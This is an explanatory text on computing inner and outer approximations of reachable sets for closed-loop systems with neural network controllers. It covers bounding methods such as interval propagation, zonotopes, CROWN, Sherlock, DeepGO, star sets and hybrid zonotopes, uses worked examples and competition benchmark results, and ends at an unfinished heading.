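# Inner and outer reachability for systems with neural network controllers

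## Neural network controllers, reachable sets and the two kinds of bound

Reachability analysis computes every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove, for example, that a car will keep its distance from the car ahead, or that a drone will settle at the right height and stay there. Simulation helps with such questions, but it gives no formal guarantee because it covers only some of the possible runs (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*).

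A neural network controller makes the proof harder because its behaviour depends on a large number of trained values that nobody chose one by one. The physical system (the plant) and the network together form a neural feedback system, the term used in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). Much of the literature calls this a "neural network control system". The exact set of reachable states is rarely computable for such a system, so software tools compute a larger set that contains it, a smaller set inside it, or both.

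### The control loop

The plant obeys a differential equation, x' = f(x, u, w). Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and x' is its rate of change. The control input u might be a motor torque. The disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, is uncontrolled but stays within known limits.

A feedforward neural network h computes u from x. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024), a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A layer is a row of neurons with the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

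A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, given inputs 1 and 3, has a total of 2·1 − 1·3 + 0.5 = −0.5. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it gives 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every number to between −1 and 1 and gives about −0.46. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), maps every number to between 0 and 1 and gives about 0.38. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth, but ReLU has a corner at 0. Its slope is undefined there, which is awkward for methods that use derivatives.

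Computing a network's output takes time, as *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) points out, so the usual model is a sampled one. Every T seconds the network receives the current state and computes a control value, which stays fixed until the next reading. From time kT to time (k+1)T the loop therefore follows

x'(t) = f(x(t), h(x(kT)), w(t)).

In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot use their tool of the same name to analyse B1, a small benchmark with two state variables, where x1' = x2 and x2' = u·x2² − x1. The network sets the control u every 0.2 seconds, so it computes 35 control values over the 7-second horizon. Each value depends on the state that the earlier ones produced.

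Because the control is constant within each interval (a zero-order hold), an analysis can alternate between the network and the plant. It bounds the network's output over all states possible when the controller reads the state, then propagates those states through the plant's equation, allowing any control within those bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) follows this scheme.

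A proof holds only for the loop as modelled, including its sampling. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) proved that a pendulum's angle stays in a safe range from half a second to one second after the start. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously. In that version, a simulated pendulum fails to reach the safe range in time, which does not contradict the proofs because the loop is different.

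### Reachable sets and their bounds

The reachable set at time t contains every state that the system can be in at that time if it starts in the given set and is subject to some admissible disturbance. The reachable tube is the union of these sets over all times up to a horizon.

*Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) also uses a stricter notion of reachability for systems with disturbances. A state is robustly reachable if, whatever the disturbance, some starting state and some choice of the free inputs lead to it. For example, suppose a is a disturbance between 3 and 5, and b is a free choice between 1 and 3. The product a·b can have any value from 3 to 15, but only the values from 5 to 9 are attainable whatever a is. The published benchmark results for RINO use the plain notion of reachability.

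No general method computes these sets exactly. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide, for every neural feedback system, whether the loop ever reaches a given target. In their proof, the loop runs a computer program. The state holds the current line number and the values of two counters. The network computes the effect of one line, and the plant passes the network's output on as the next state. The programs can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test for zero, but no algorithm can decide which of them halt, so no algorithm can decide whether the loop reaches the state that stands for halting. The result holds even for a network with six hidden layers and a single starting state.

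This result concerns runs of unlimited length. A fixed horizon makes the question decidable for some systems, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. For one pass through a ReLU network, with linear inequalities describing the input and output sets, the question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case.

Tools therefore compute guaranteed approximations. An outer approximation O contains the reachable set R, and an inner approximation I lies inside it, so I ⊆ R ⊆ O. The gap is the part of O outside I. For intervals, its size is the difference between the two widths.

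One of Goubault and Putot's examples can be checked by hand. As x runs from 2 to 3, the function x² − x runs from 2 to 6. Suppose a tool uses only the function's value at the midpoint, 3.75, and the fact that its slope stays between 3 and 5. Moving half a unit from the midpoint with a slope of at most 5 changes the value by at most 2.5, so [1.25, 6.25] is an outer approximation of the range. A slope of at least 3 changes the value by at least 1.5 in each direction, so the function must take every value in [2.25, 5.25], which is an inner approximation. The outer interval is 2 wider than the inner one.

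### What each bound can prove

Let L be a set of unsafe states. If O misses L at every time up to the horizon, no trajectory can enter L, and the outcome is *verified*. If I meets L at some time, at least one real trajectory enters L, and the outcome is *refuted*. If O overlaps L and I does not, the outcome is *unresolved*.

The values of x² − x above can serve as the states of a toy system, whose true maximum is 6. If every value above 7 is unsafe, the outer interval contains no unsafe values and the property is verified. If every value above 5 is unsafe, the inner interval contains some unsafe values and the property is refuted. If the limit is 6.1, the outer interval crosses it but the inner one does not, so the check is unresolved even though the system is safe. The outer interval's overlap with the unsafe values is then a spurious violation. The check is also unresolved if the limit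 is 5.5, but in that case the system is unsafe. The outer interval alone does not distinguish these two cases, and in this example adding the inner interval does not help.

An inner approximation sometimes helps to confirm a violation. In B1, with a sigmoid network, Goubault and Putot check whether x1 ever exceeds 1. The outer approximation includes values above 1, which alone shows only that a violation is possible. The inner approximation also includes values above 1, so the violation is real.

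Properties that require reaching a goal use the bounds differently. In the competition's navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle for six seconds, and must end inside a goal square. To prove that the robot avoids the obstacle, the outer sets must not intersect it. To prove that the robot always reaches the goal, the outer set at six seconds must lie entirely inside the goal square, because if it only overlaps the square, some trajectories may end outside it. An inner set that overlaps the goal proves only that at least one trajectory arrives. If the inner set covers the whole goal, the system can reach every point in it.

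| Property | Proved when | Disproved when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trajectory enters the unsafe set | the outer set misses it at all times | the inner set meets it at some time |
| Every trajectory is in the goal at time t | the outer set at t lies inside the goal | the inner set at t has a point outside the goal |
| Some trajectory is in the goal at time t | the inner set at t meets the goal | the outer set at t misses the goal |
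| Trajectories reach every point of the goal at time t | the inner set at t covers the goal | the outer set at t leaves part of the goal out |

Deadlines complicate this. In TORA, another benchmark, a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring, and the state must enter a goal region at some moment within 5 seconds. An outer set that lies inside the goal at one moment is sufficient to verify the property but not necessary, since different trajectories may arrive at different moments. Refuting it is harder still and takes either one trajectory that stays outside the goal throughout or outer sets that never touch the goal. Inner sets that extend outside the goal at every moment are not enough, because a different trajectory may be outside each time. An analysis that runs backwards from the goal or an unsafe region must distinguish the states from which every trajectory arrives there from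 those from which at least one does.

### How tools represent sets

The simplest way to represent a set is with an interval for each variable. Intervals take little computation, but they lose the links between quantities. Wan (2018) gives the example x(10 − x) with x between 3 and 5. Interval arithmetic multiplies [3, 5] by [5, 7] and gets [15, 35], while the true range is [21, 25]. The value 35 would need x to be 5 in one factor and 3 in the other. This looseness is called dependency loss, and it can occur at many points in a control loop because the control is a function of the state.

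An affine form keeps the link between related quantities by writing each one as a centre plus weighted noise terms, which lie between −1 and 1 and can be shared. Here x is 4 + e and 10 − x is 6 − e, where e is a shared noise term, so their product is 24 + 2e − e². An affine form cannot contain e², but −e² lies between −1 and 0, so −0.5 + 0.5d can replace it, where d is a new noise term. The result, 23.5 + 2e + 0.5d, has the range [21, 26], slightly wider than the true range of [21, 25].

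Several affine forms that share noise terms describe a zonotope, a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre. Althoff and colleagues define it as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. For example, the centre (0, 0) and the generators (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1) give a thin rectangle along the diagonal. Zonotopes can also serve as inner sets. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2024) obtains such inner sets for systems of differential equations by excluding the states that trajectories reach from the boundary of the starting set.

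The slopes of a function of several variables form a matrix, the Jacobian, in which each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. For the product a·b, with a between 3 and 5 and b between 1 and 3, the entry for a is b and the entry for b is a, so the entries lie in [1, 3] and [3, 5]. For a control loop, the Jacobian gives the rate at which the state at time t changes with each starting value. Bounds on these rates are used in the same way as the slopes 3 and 5 were for x² − x.

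### Projections and joint ranges

Consider x and y = 10 − x, again with x between 3 and 5. The projections are the ranges of each variable alone, [3, 5] for x and [5, 7] for y. The joint range is the set of pairs (x, y) that can occur, which is the diagonal line segment from (3, 7) to (5, 5). The projections span a square of area 4, while the segment inside it has zero area.

If the unsafe set restricts several variables together, inner projections that overlap the unsafe range of every variable are not enough on their own to refute safety. Suppose a state is unsafe when x is below 3.5 and y is below 5.5. Each condition can hold, but never both at once, since y is above 6.5 whenever x is below 3.5. In the competition's attitude control benchmark, the unsafe set is a box in six variables. Outer projections are easier to use, because if the outer interval of even one variable misses the unsafe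 range of that variable, the state cannot be in the box.

A joint inner approximation would resolve this, but it has to fit inside the joint range, and no rectangle with positive area fits inside a line. Goubault and Putot encounter this problem with B1, where after some time the sampled states lie almost on a curve and a joint inner set becomes extremely hard to compute. The joint inner set can be empty even when the inner projections are not. An empty inner set may therefore reflect the shape of the reachable set more than a loose outer bound.

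### False alarm or real violation

Goubault and Putot ask whether a failed verification means that the controller violates the property or that the analysis raised a false alarm. An engineer needs the answer to decide whether to retrain the network or compute tighter bounds.

When a tool fails to verify a controller, its bounds may be too loose or the controller may violate its specification. Both happened in the 2026 competition. JuliaReach left a quadrotor benchmark unresolved, while CORA verified it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. CORA could not resolve one of the two double-pendulum controllers, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified. In both cases the controller met its specification, and the unsuccessful tool's bounds were too loose. For the other double-pendulum controller, all three tools found a trajectory that violates the specification. A spacecraft docking benchmark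 remains open. Simulations look well behaved, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach could complete the proof. Without a proof from another tool, an engineer would want to know whether the gap between inner and outer bounds can show which explanation is correct.

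## Bounding the outputs of the network alone

An analysis that alternates between the network and the plant needs bounds on the network's output at every sampling time. Computing these bounds requires only the network and the known set of its inputs, usually a box with one interval for each state variable.

A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to analyze by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The neurons' totals are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). If both totals are positive, y equals 2·x1. If only one is positive, y equals that total, and if neither is, y is 0. None of these values can exceed 2, so the true range of y is [0, 2].

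### Outer bounds

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes the input intervals through the network layer by layer. Here z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2] and their sum lies in [0, 4]. The sum would equal 4 only if z1 and z2 were both 2, which would require x1 = 2. The error builds up in deeper networks. As Khalife, Farhood and Garoche explain in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), the boxes include combinations of neuron values that the network never produces together, even though each value is possible on its own.

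Zonotope propagation tracks the dependence between neurons through shared noise terms. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the totals are exactly e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. The ReLU is not linear, so the method encloses it in a band. For totals between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, and the affine form z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5d covers that band, where d is a new noise term for each neuron. Adding the two neurons' outputs cancels e2 and leaves e1 + 1 + 0.5d1 + 0.5d2, which has the range [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but the lower bound is looser because the band extends below zero, while ReLU outputs are never negative.

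Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN and its successor α-CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel. In the example the upper line is again z/2 + 1, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. The method starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. (Where a neuron has a negative weight, the two lines swap roles.) For the upper bound this gives

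y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower bound, a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 gives only y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by numerical optimisation. Here it gives [0, 3], the tightest of the three outer intervals. This is still 1 wider than the true range because at the input (1, 0), where both totals are 1, the upper line allows each neuron an output of 1.5 instead of 1.

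Only neurons whose total can have either sign cause this looseness. A neuron that is off for every input in the box contributes exactly 0, and one that is always on passes its total through unchanged. A smaller input box therefore usually gives tighter bounds, because the bands are narrower and fewer neurons need one.

### Inner bounds from evaluated inputs

Inner approximation requires much simpler methods. Running the network on one input gives an output that the network certainly attains. In the example, the input (−1, 0) gives 0 and the input (1, 0) gives 2.

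As the input moves along the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the output changes continuously from 0 to 2, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in between. Two evaluations therefore prove that [0, 2] is an inner approximation. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) relies on the same property for networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons, all of which are continuous.

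The argument works only if the input set is connected. Suppose x2 is 0 and x1 lies in either [−1, −0.5] or [0.5, 1]. Then y is either 0 or at least 1, so it never takes the values in between.

The continuity argument also works only for a single output. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each output takes every value from 0 to 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) does not, because one of the outputs is always 0. Continuity guarantees only that some path of attained pairs joins (1, 0) to (0, 1), and here that path runs through (0, 0). For a controller that drives several motors, separate inner intervals show which commands each motor can receive, but not which combinations can occur.

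An output that the network attains on the input box may not occur in the closed loop. If the box is a loose enclosure of the reachable states, the input that produces this output may be a state that no trajectory visits. The inner interval for the control may then be too wide to be an inner bound on the control values in the closed loop.

### Searching from both sides

An inner interval built from evaluated inputs is tight only if some of those inputs produce outputs near the true minimum and maximum. Several tools search for these extreme outputs and prove when the values they have found are close enough, which gives both an inner and an outer interval.

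Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Sherlock, one of the earliest tools for bounding a network's outputs. It handles ReLU networks with one output. To find the largest output, Sherlock starts from a sample input and moves to inputs with larger outputs. All inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region in which the network is linear, so a linear program can find the largest output in that region. When this search stops improving, at some value v, Sherlock checks whether any input at all gives an output of at least v + δ, where δ is a tolerance that the user chooses. If such an input exists, the search resumes from there. Otherwise, Sherlock reports v + δ as the upper bound.

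The check is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with total z and output r gets a variable t that is 0 or 1, and the constraints

r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z + M·t, r ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is a very large constant. With t = 0 they force r to equal z, and with t = 1 they force r to be 0.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the search starts at (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so the output is 0 everywhere nearby and local search can't increase it. With δ = 0.001, the mixed-integer program finds an input with an output of at least 0.001, such as (0.1, 0). Both neurons are on at that point, so y = 2·x1, and a linear program moves to x1 = 1, where y is 2. No input gives 2.001, so Sherlock stops and reports 2.001.

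Dutta and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, because every round raises the value by at least δ and the output has a maximum. When it stops, the reported bound u is at least the true maximum and at most δ above it, and the network attains the value u − δ. A second search bounds the minimum from below by l in the same way. The two searches give an outer interval [l, u] and an inner interval [l + δ, u − δ], so their widths differ by 2δ.

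Sherlock's drawback is that it must solve a mixed-integer program, which can be slow. It found the control range [−2.68772, 3.00263] for a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons. A network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons took almost ten minutes. Random networks were harder. Sherlock finished none of 100 networks within 20 minutes when they had 10 inputs, 250 neurons and about half of their weights at zero. When only 5% of the weights were nonzero, it finished 99 of 100.

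DeepGO, the tool of Ruan and colleagues, avoids integer programs and uses only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant K, meaning that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Fix x2 at 0 in the example, so that y = 2·ReLU(x1). The steepest slope is 2, so K = 3 is a safe choice. To find the minimum over x1, DeepGO first evaluates the network at the two ends of its range, which gives 0 and 2. The output can fall no faster than 3 per unit, so it stays above the lines that fall inward from these two points at that slope. The lines meet at x1 = −1/3 at a height of −2, so the minimum lies between −2 and 0, the lowest output seen so far. Evaluating the network at −1/3 gives 0 and replaces the dip in the lower bound with two shallower ones, both reaching −1. After two more evaluations, the lower bound is −0.5. The search stops when the lowest evaluated output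 and the lower bound differ by no more than a chosen error ε.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches, so each evaluation over x1 is itself a search over x2, and so on. The errors of the levels add up. The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the number of neurons. A plain nested search with 50 evaluations per input would need 2,500 evaluations for two inputs but more than 15 billion for six, though DeepGO's adaptive version concentrates on the most promising searches. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) names the number of varying inputs as the method's main restriction.

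Ruan and colleagues report bounding the outputs of a two-input network with 1,000 neurons in 1.8 seconds, whereas Sherlock had taken almost eight minutes. The comparison is rough because they used Sherlock's times from the earlier paper and trained their own networks on the same functions.

The guarantee DeepGO gives when it stops holds only if K is large enough. A large K makes the search slow, so the practical version estimates K from the slopes between the points evaluated so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many evaluations, but the search stops after finitely many. If the output is flat apart from a narrow spike between two evaluated points, the estimated slope is 0, the two bounds coincide and the search ends without finding the spike. The attained values remain a valid inner bound,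 but the outer bound is wrong. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K the same way. Sherlock's integer program does not have this weakness.

### Why the exact range is hard to compute

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that ReLU verification is NP-complete, according to Dutta and colleagues. The problem is in NP because the network is linear once the on/off state of every neuron is given, and a linear program can then quickly check whether an input with those states violates the property. The hard part is finding the right states among the 2^N combinations for N neurons.

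A construction by Ruan and colleagues shows why a fast way to compute reachable outputs is unlikely to exist. It starts from a logical formula made of three-term clauses such as "a or not b or c", all of which must hold. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable, and a positive input stands for true. For each variable v, the neuron ReLU(v) is positive when v is true, and ReLU(−v) is positive when v is false. Each clause has another neuron that adds up the three values matching the clause's terms, so this neuron is positive exactly when at least one term holds. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all the clause neurons positive, so a fast way to compute reachable outputs would also solve the logical problem quickly.

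This is a worst-case result. Controllers often have few inputs and at most a few hundred neurons, and for many of them computing an exact answer is feasible.

### Exact output sets for ReLU networks

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input set. The star-set method, which *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes step by step, finds the output of every region. A star is like a zonotope, except that the factors on its generators may have to satisfy further linear inequalities. At each neuron whose input can have either sign, the method cuts the star in two, then sets the neuron's value to 0 on the negative side and leaves the positive side unchanged. The output set is the union of the resulting stars.

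In the two-neuron example, the pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Cutting at z1 = 0 and then at z2 = 0 gives four triangles. The ReLUs leave the triangle where z1 and z2 are both positive unchanged, collapse two others to line segments, and collapse the fourth to the point (0, 0). The sum y ranges over [0, 2] on each of the first three pieces and equals 0 on the fourth. The union of these ranges is [0, 2], the true range, so the inner and outer bounds coincide. The method also works for several outputs jointly, where the intermediate value argument fails.

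For a layer of N neurons, the cutting can produce 2^N sets in the worst case, according to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). The number is usually much smaller because it equals the number of linear regions, as *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) points out, and most on/off combinations never occur. *SyReNN* (2021) cites a theorem by Hanin and Rolnick that the expected number of regions in randomly initialised networks grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give N^n as a rule of thumb for N neurons and n inputs. One of their random networks, with 2 inputs and 20 neurons, has 166 regions, compared with 400 by the rule of thumb and about a million conceivable on/off combinations. With a few hundred neurons, the count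 can still reach 100,000 to a million.

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, RPM, works region by region rather than layer by layer. It starts from one region of the input set, uses linear programs to find that region's faces, crosses each face by switching the corresponding neurons on or off, and continues from neighbour to neighbour until the regions fill the input set. If RPM stops early, it has still computed the exact outputs of every region visited, and their union is an inner approximation, whereas a layer-by-layer method that stops early has produced no outputs. RPM can refute a safety property as soon as one region contains a violation, but it can verify one only after processing every region.

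An approximate version of the star method keeps a single star, so the number of pieces doesn't grow. It encloses the ReLU at a neuron in the triangle formed by the lines r = 0, r = z and the upper line that CROWN also uses, which adds one variable, instead of cutting the star there. In the two-neuron example it gives [0, 3], the same interval as CROWN. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact version was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and the approximate version about 118 times faster. The tool *NNV* (2020) offers both versions.

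A hybrid zonotope represents all the pieces as one set. It is a zonotope whose noise terms must satisfy linear equations, with extra terms that can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of these binary terms selects one convex piece. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) showed how to represent a ReLU network's output set exactly in this form, but the representation grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

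A year later, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) gave an encoding that grows linearly with the number of neurons. The graph of a single ReLU consists of two line segments, one flat and one rising, and the paper encodes each neuron's graph with four ordinary noise terms, one binary term and three equations. A controller with 100 neurons therefore adds 400 ordinary terms, 100 binary terms and 300 equations to those of its input set. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result because, although the set is quick to write down, even checking whether it contains any point requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

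### Exact sets around the loop

The same methods apply to a closed loop if the plant is linear and advances in discrete steps, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·h(x(t)), where A and B are fixed matrices. Linear maps turn stars into stars and hybrid zonotopes into hybrid zonotopes, so they introduce no approximation.

Bounding the two terms of the sum separately can give too large a set, because both depend on the same state. For example, suppose x(t+1) = x(t) − ReLU(x(t)), with x(t) between −1 and 1. Negative states stay where they are and positive ones move to 0, so the exact next set is [−1, 0]. Subtracting the range of the control, [0, 1], from the range of x, [−1, 1], as though they were independent gives [−2, 1]. This is a case of dependency loss. Zhang and Xu avoid it by writing the state and the control in the same noise terms before adding them.

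For a controller with N neurons and a plant with n state variables, the representation in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) grows by 4N ordinary terms, N binary terms and 3N + n equations per step. With 100 neurons and two state variables, 20 steps add 8,000 ordinary terms, 2,000 binary terms and 6,040 equations. Checking safety means solving one mixed-integer program per step, which has a solution exactly when some trajectory enters the unsafe set at that step. The check may not finish, but if it does, the outcome is either *verified* or *refuted*.

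Exact analysis is also possible when the plant is piecewise linear, because the closed loop is then piecewise linear too. Vincent and Schwager analysed the closed loop of TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The loop had about 100,000 linear regions, a hundred times as many as other approaches had handled. They ran the loop backwards to find states from which the aircraft converges to its target.

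These methods cannot handle most of the benchmarks in the yearly competition because the plants are nonlinear. B1, for example, contains the term u·x2², and the image of a star under a nonlinear map is in general not a star. Zhang and colleagues suggest enclosing a nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear bounds, but the computed set is then no longer exact. The methods also rely on enumerating a network's linear regions, which tanh and sigmoid controllers don't have. Finally, a discrete-time model covers the states only at the sampling times, so even its exact reachable set omits the states in between.

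### Output bounds in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, treat some neurons exactly and approximate others within the same network. They first compute a range for every neuron with CROWN. If the range lies mostly on one side of zero, they enclose the ReLU in a triangle. Otherwise, they represent its graph exactly with a binary term. One parameter sets how lopsided the range must be for the triangle to be used. A second parameter removes neurons that contribute little to the next layer and replaces their contribution with an interval. With both parameters at zero, the output set is exact. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, had earlier shrunk networks by merging neurons and using intervals as the smaller network's weights.

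On an image classifier, the removal step cut the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 2,613. In tests on handwritten digits, the method was only slightly more precise than α-CROWN. Under the largest disturbance, it proved that the larger of two networks classifies 68.8% of the images correctly, compared with 66.7% for α-CROWN. It took 3.6 seconds per image, while α-CROWN took 0.7.

Khalife and colleagues give the most detailed recent comparison of widths. They enclose each neuron's graph with quadratic inequalities instead of straight lines and compute the output bounds with semidefinite programs, which are related to linear programs but take more computation to solve. For ReLU networks, they also constrain groups of neurons jointly and propagate polytopes instead of boxes through the layers. The differences between the methods were large on ACAS Xu.

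| Method | Average width of the first output's interval | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khalife and colleagues, tightest variant | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytope step |
| NNV (approximate stars) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN (linear bounds) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA (zonotopes) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

All four intervals are outer bounds, so the exact range is no wider than the tightest of them. The intervals from the approximate stars are therefore on average at least 3.6 times as wide as the exact range, and those from the zonotopes at least 56 times as wide. Without inner bounds, the comparison cannot determine how much wider the tightest interval is than the exact range.

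The ranking of tools by tightness changes with the network. On random tanh networks with two to six hidden layers, CORA's intervals were only 10% to 36% wider than those of Khalife and colleagues, and narrower than NNV's in most of the configurations they list. α-CROWN's bounds were up to 24.5% tighter than the semidefinite method's on narrow, deep networks and up to 26.6% looser on wide ones. A tool's result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how loose its bounds are on another.

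Khalife and colleagues also tested a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with 27 inputs, 128 tanh neurons and 4 outputs. Their bounds were on average only 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. They took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 18.6 for NNV, 3.6 for α-CROWN and 0.19 for CORA. In a closed loop, the bounds must be recomputed at every control step. Over 35 steps, as in B1, the semidefinite bounds would take about 17 minutes and CORA's about 7 seconds.

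## Inner and outer bounds on the closed loop from its derivatives

Bounding the network and the plant in turn gives an outer set for the closed loop but not an inner one, because the intermediate boxes may contain states that no trajectory visits. Only the starting states are certain to occur.

Goubault and Putot's method treats a run as a function from the starting state to the state at time t, and derives an inner and an outer interval from bounds on that function's slopes. *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2017) introduced the method for differential equations without a network. Few inner methods existed then, and most ran the system backwards and relied on optimisation or topological conditions. In 2022 the tool RINO extended the method to controllers with tanh or sigmoid neurons, and Goubault and Putot present it as the first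 way to compute inner approximations for closed loops with these controllers.

### The mean-value theorem

Let f be a continuously differentiable function with one output, and let each input xᵢ lie within a radius rᵢ of the centre of its interval. Suppose that the value of f at the centre lies in [a, b], and that the absolute slope of f in xᵢ stays between mᵢ and Mᵢ everywhere in the box. Then the interval

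[a − ΣMᵢrᵢ, b + ΣMᵢrᵢ]

is an outer approximation of the range of f, and

[b − Σmᵢrᵢ, a + Σmᵢrᵢ]

is an inner approximation. If the lower end of the second interval exceeds its upper end, the inner approximation is empty. The function x² − x on [2, 3] is a case with one input, where a = b = 3.75, r = 0.5, m = 3 and M = 5.

The outer half holds because moving from the centre to any other point of the box changes f by at most ΣMᵢrᵢ. The inner half, which Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, base on earlier work by Goldsztejn, takes a few more steps:

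1. If mᵢ is above zero, the slope in xᵢ is never zero. It varies continuously over the box, so it cannot change sign, and f either rises with xᵢ everywhere or falls with xᵢ everywhere.
2. Start at the centre and move each such input to the end of its interval that raises f, leaving the other inputs where they are. Each move raises f by at least mᵢrᵢ, so the value at this high point is at least f(centre) + Σmᵢrᵢ.
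3. Moving the same inputs to their opposite ends leads to a low point, where the value is at most f(centre) − Σmᵢrᵢ.
4. The straight line from the low point to the high point stays inside the box. Since f is continuous, it takes every value between f(centre) − Σmᵢrᵢ and f(centre) + Σmᵢrᵢ along that line.
5. The exact value at the centre may be unknown, but it lies between a and b. Wherever it lies, the values from b − Σmᵢrᵢ to a + Σmᵢrᵢ all occur.

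Neither interval can be improved without more information, because a linear function that satisfies the same assumptions can have either one as its exact range. The range is f(centre) ± Σmᵢrᵢ if the slopes are mᵢ, and f(centre) ± ΣMᵢrᵢ if they are Mᵢ.

Goubault and Putot's own statement of the theorem requires slightly less. It changes one input at a time, so it needs bounds on the slope in the second input only where the first input is at its centre. Take the product v·y with v between 3 and 5 and y between 1 and 3, whose true range is [3, 15]. Its value at the centre is 8, its slope in v is y, and its slope in y is v. With both slopes bounded over the whole box, the theorem gives the inner interval [4, 12] and the outer interval [0, 16]. If the slope in y is bounded only at v = 4, it is exactly 4, and the intervals improve to [3, 13] and [1, 15].

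### What the gap measures

The outer interval has width (b − a) + 2ΣMᵢrᵢ and the inner one has width 2Σmᵢrᵢ − (b − a). The difference is

gap = 2(b − a) + 2Σ(Mᵢ − mᵢ)rᵢ.

The term 2(b − a) comes from uncertainty about the value at the centre, which widens the outer interval and narrows the inner one by the same amount. The other term comes from variation in the slopes. A linear function has no gap if its slopes and its value at the centre are known exactly. For a smooth function, the slope term falls quickly as the box shrinks, because Mᵢ − mᵢ shrinks along with rᵢ. On [2.25, 2.75] the slope of x² − x lies between 3.5 and 4.5, so the gap is 0.5, a quarter of the gap on [2, 3].

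In practice mᵢ and Mᵢ come from an outer approximation of the slopes. If that approximation is loose, the gap is large even when the slopes hardly vary.

An input whose slope may be zero has mᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the inner interval. If every mᵢ is 0, the inner interval is [b, a], which is a single point when a = b and empty otherwise. For example, the function x² on [−1, 1] has the value 0 at the centre and an absolute slope between 0 and 2. Its range is [0, 1], but the inner approximation contains only 0. The constant function 0 has the same centre value and satisfies the same slope bounds, so no larger inner set follows from this information.

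### A loop with a tanh controller

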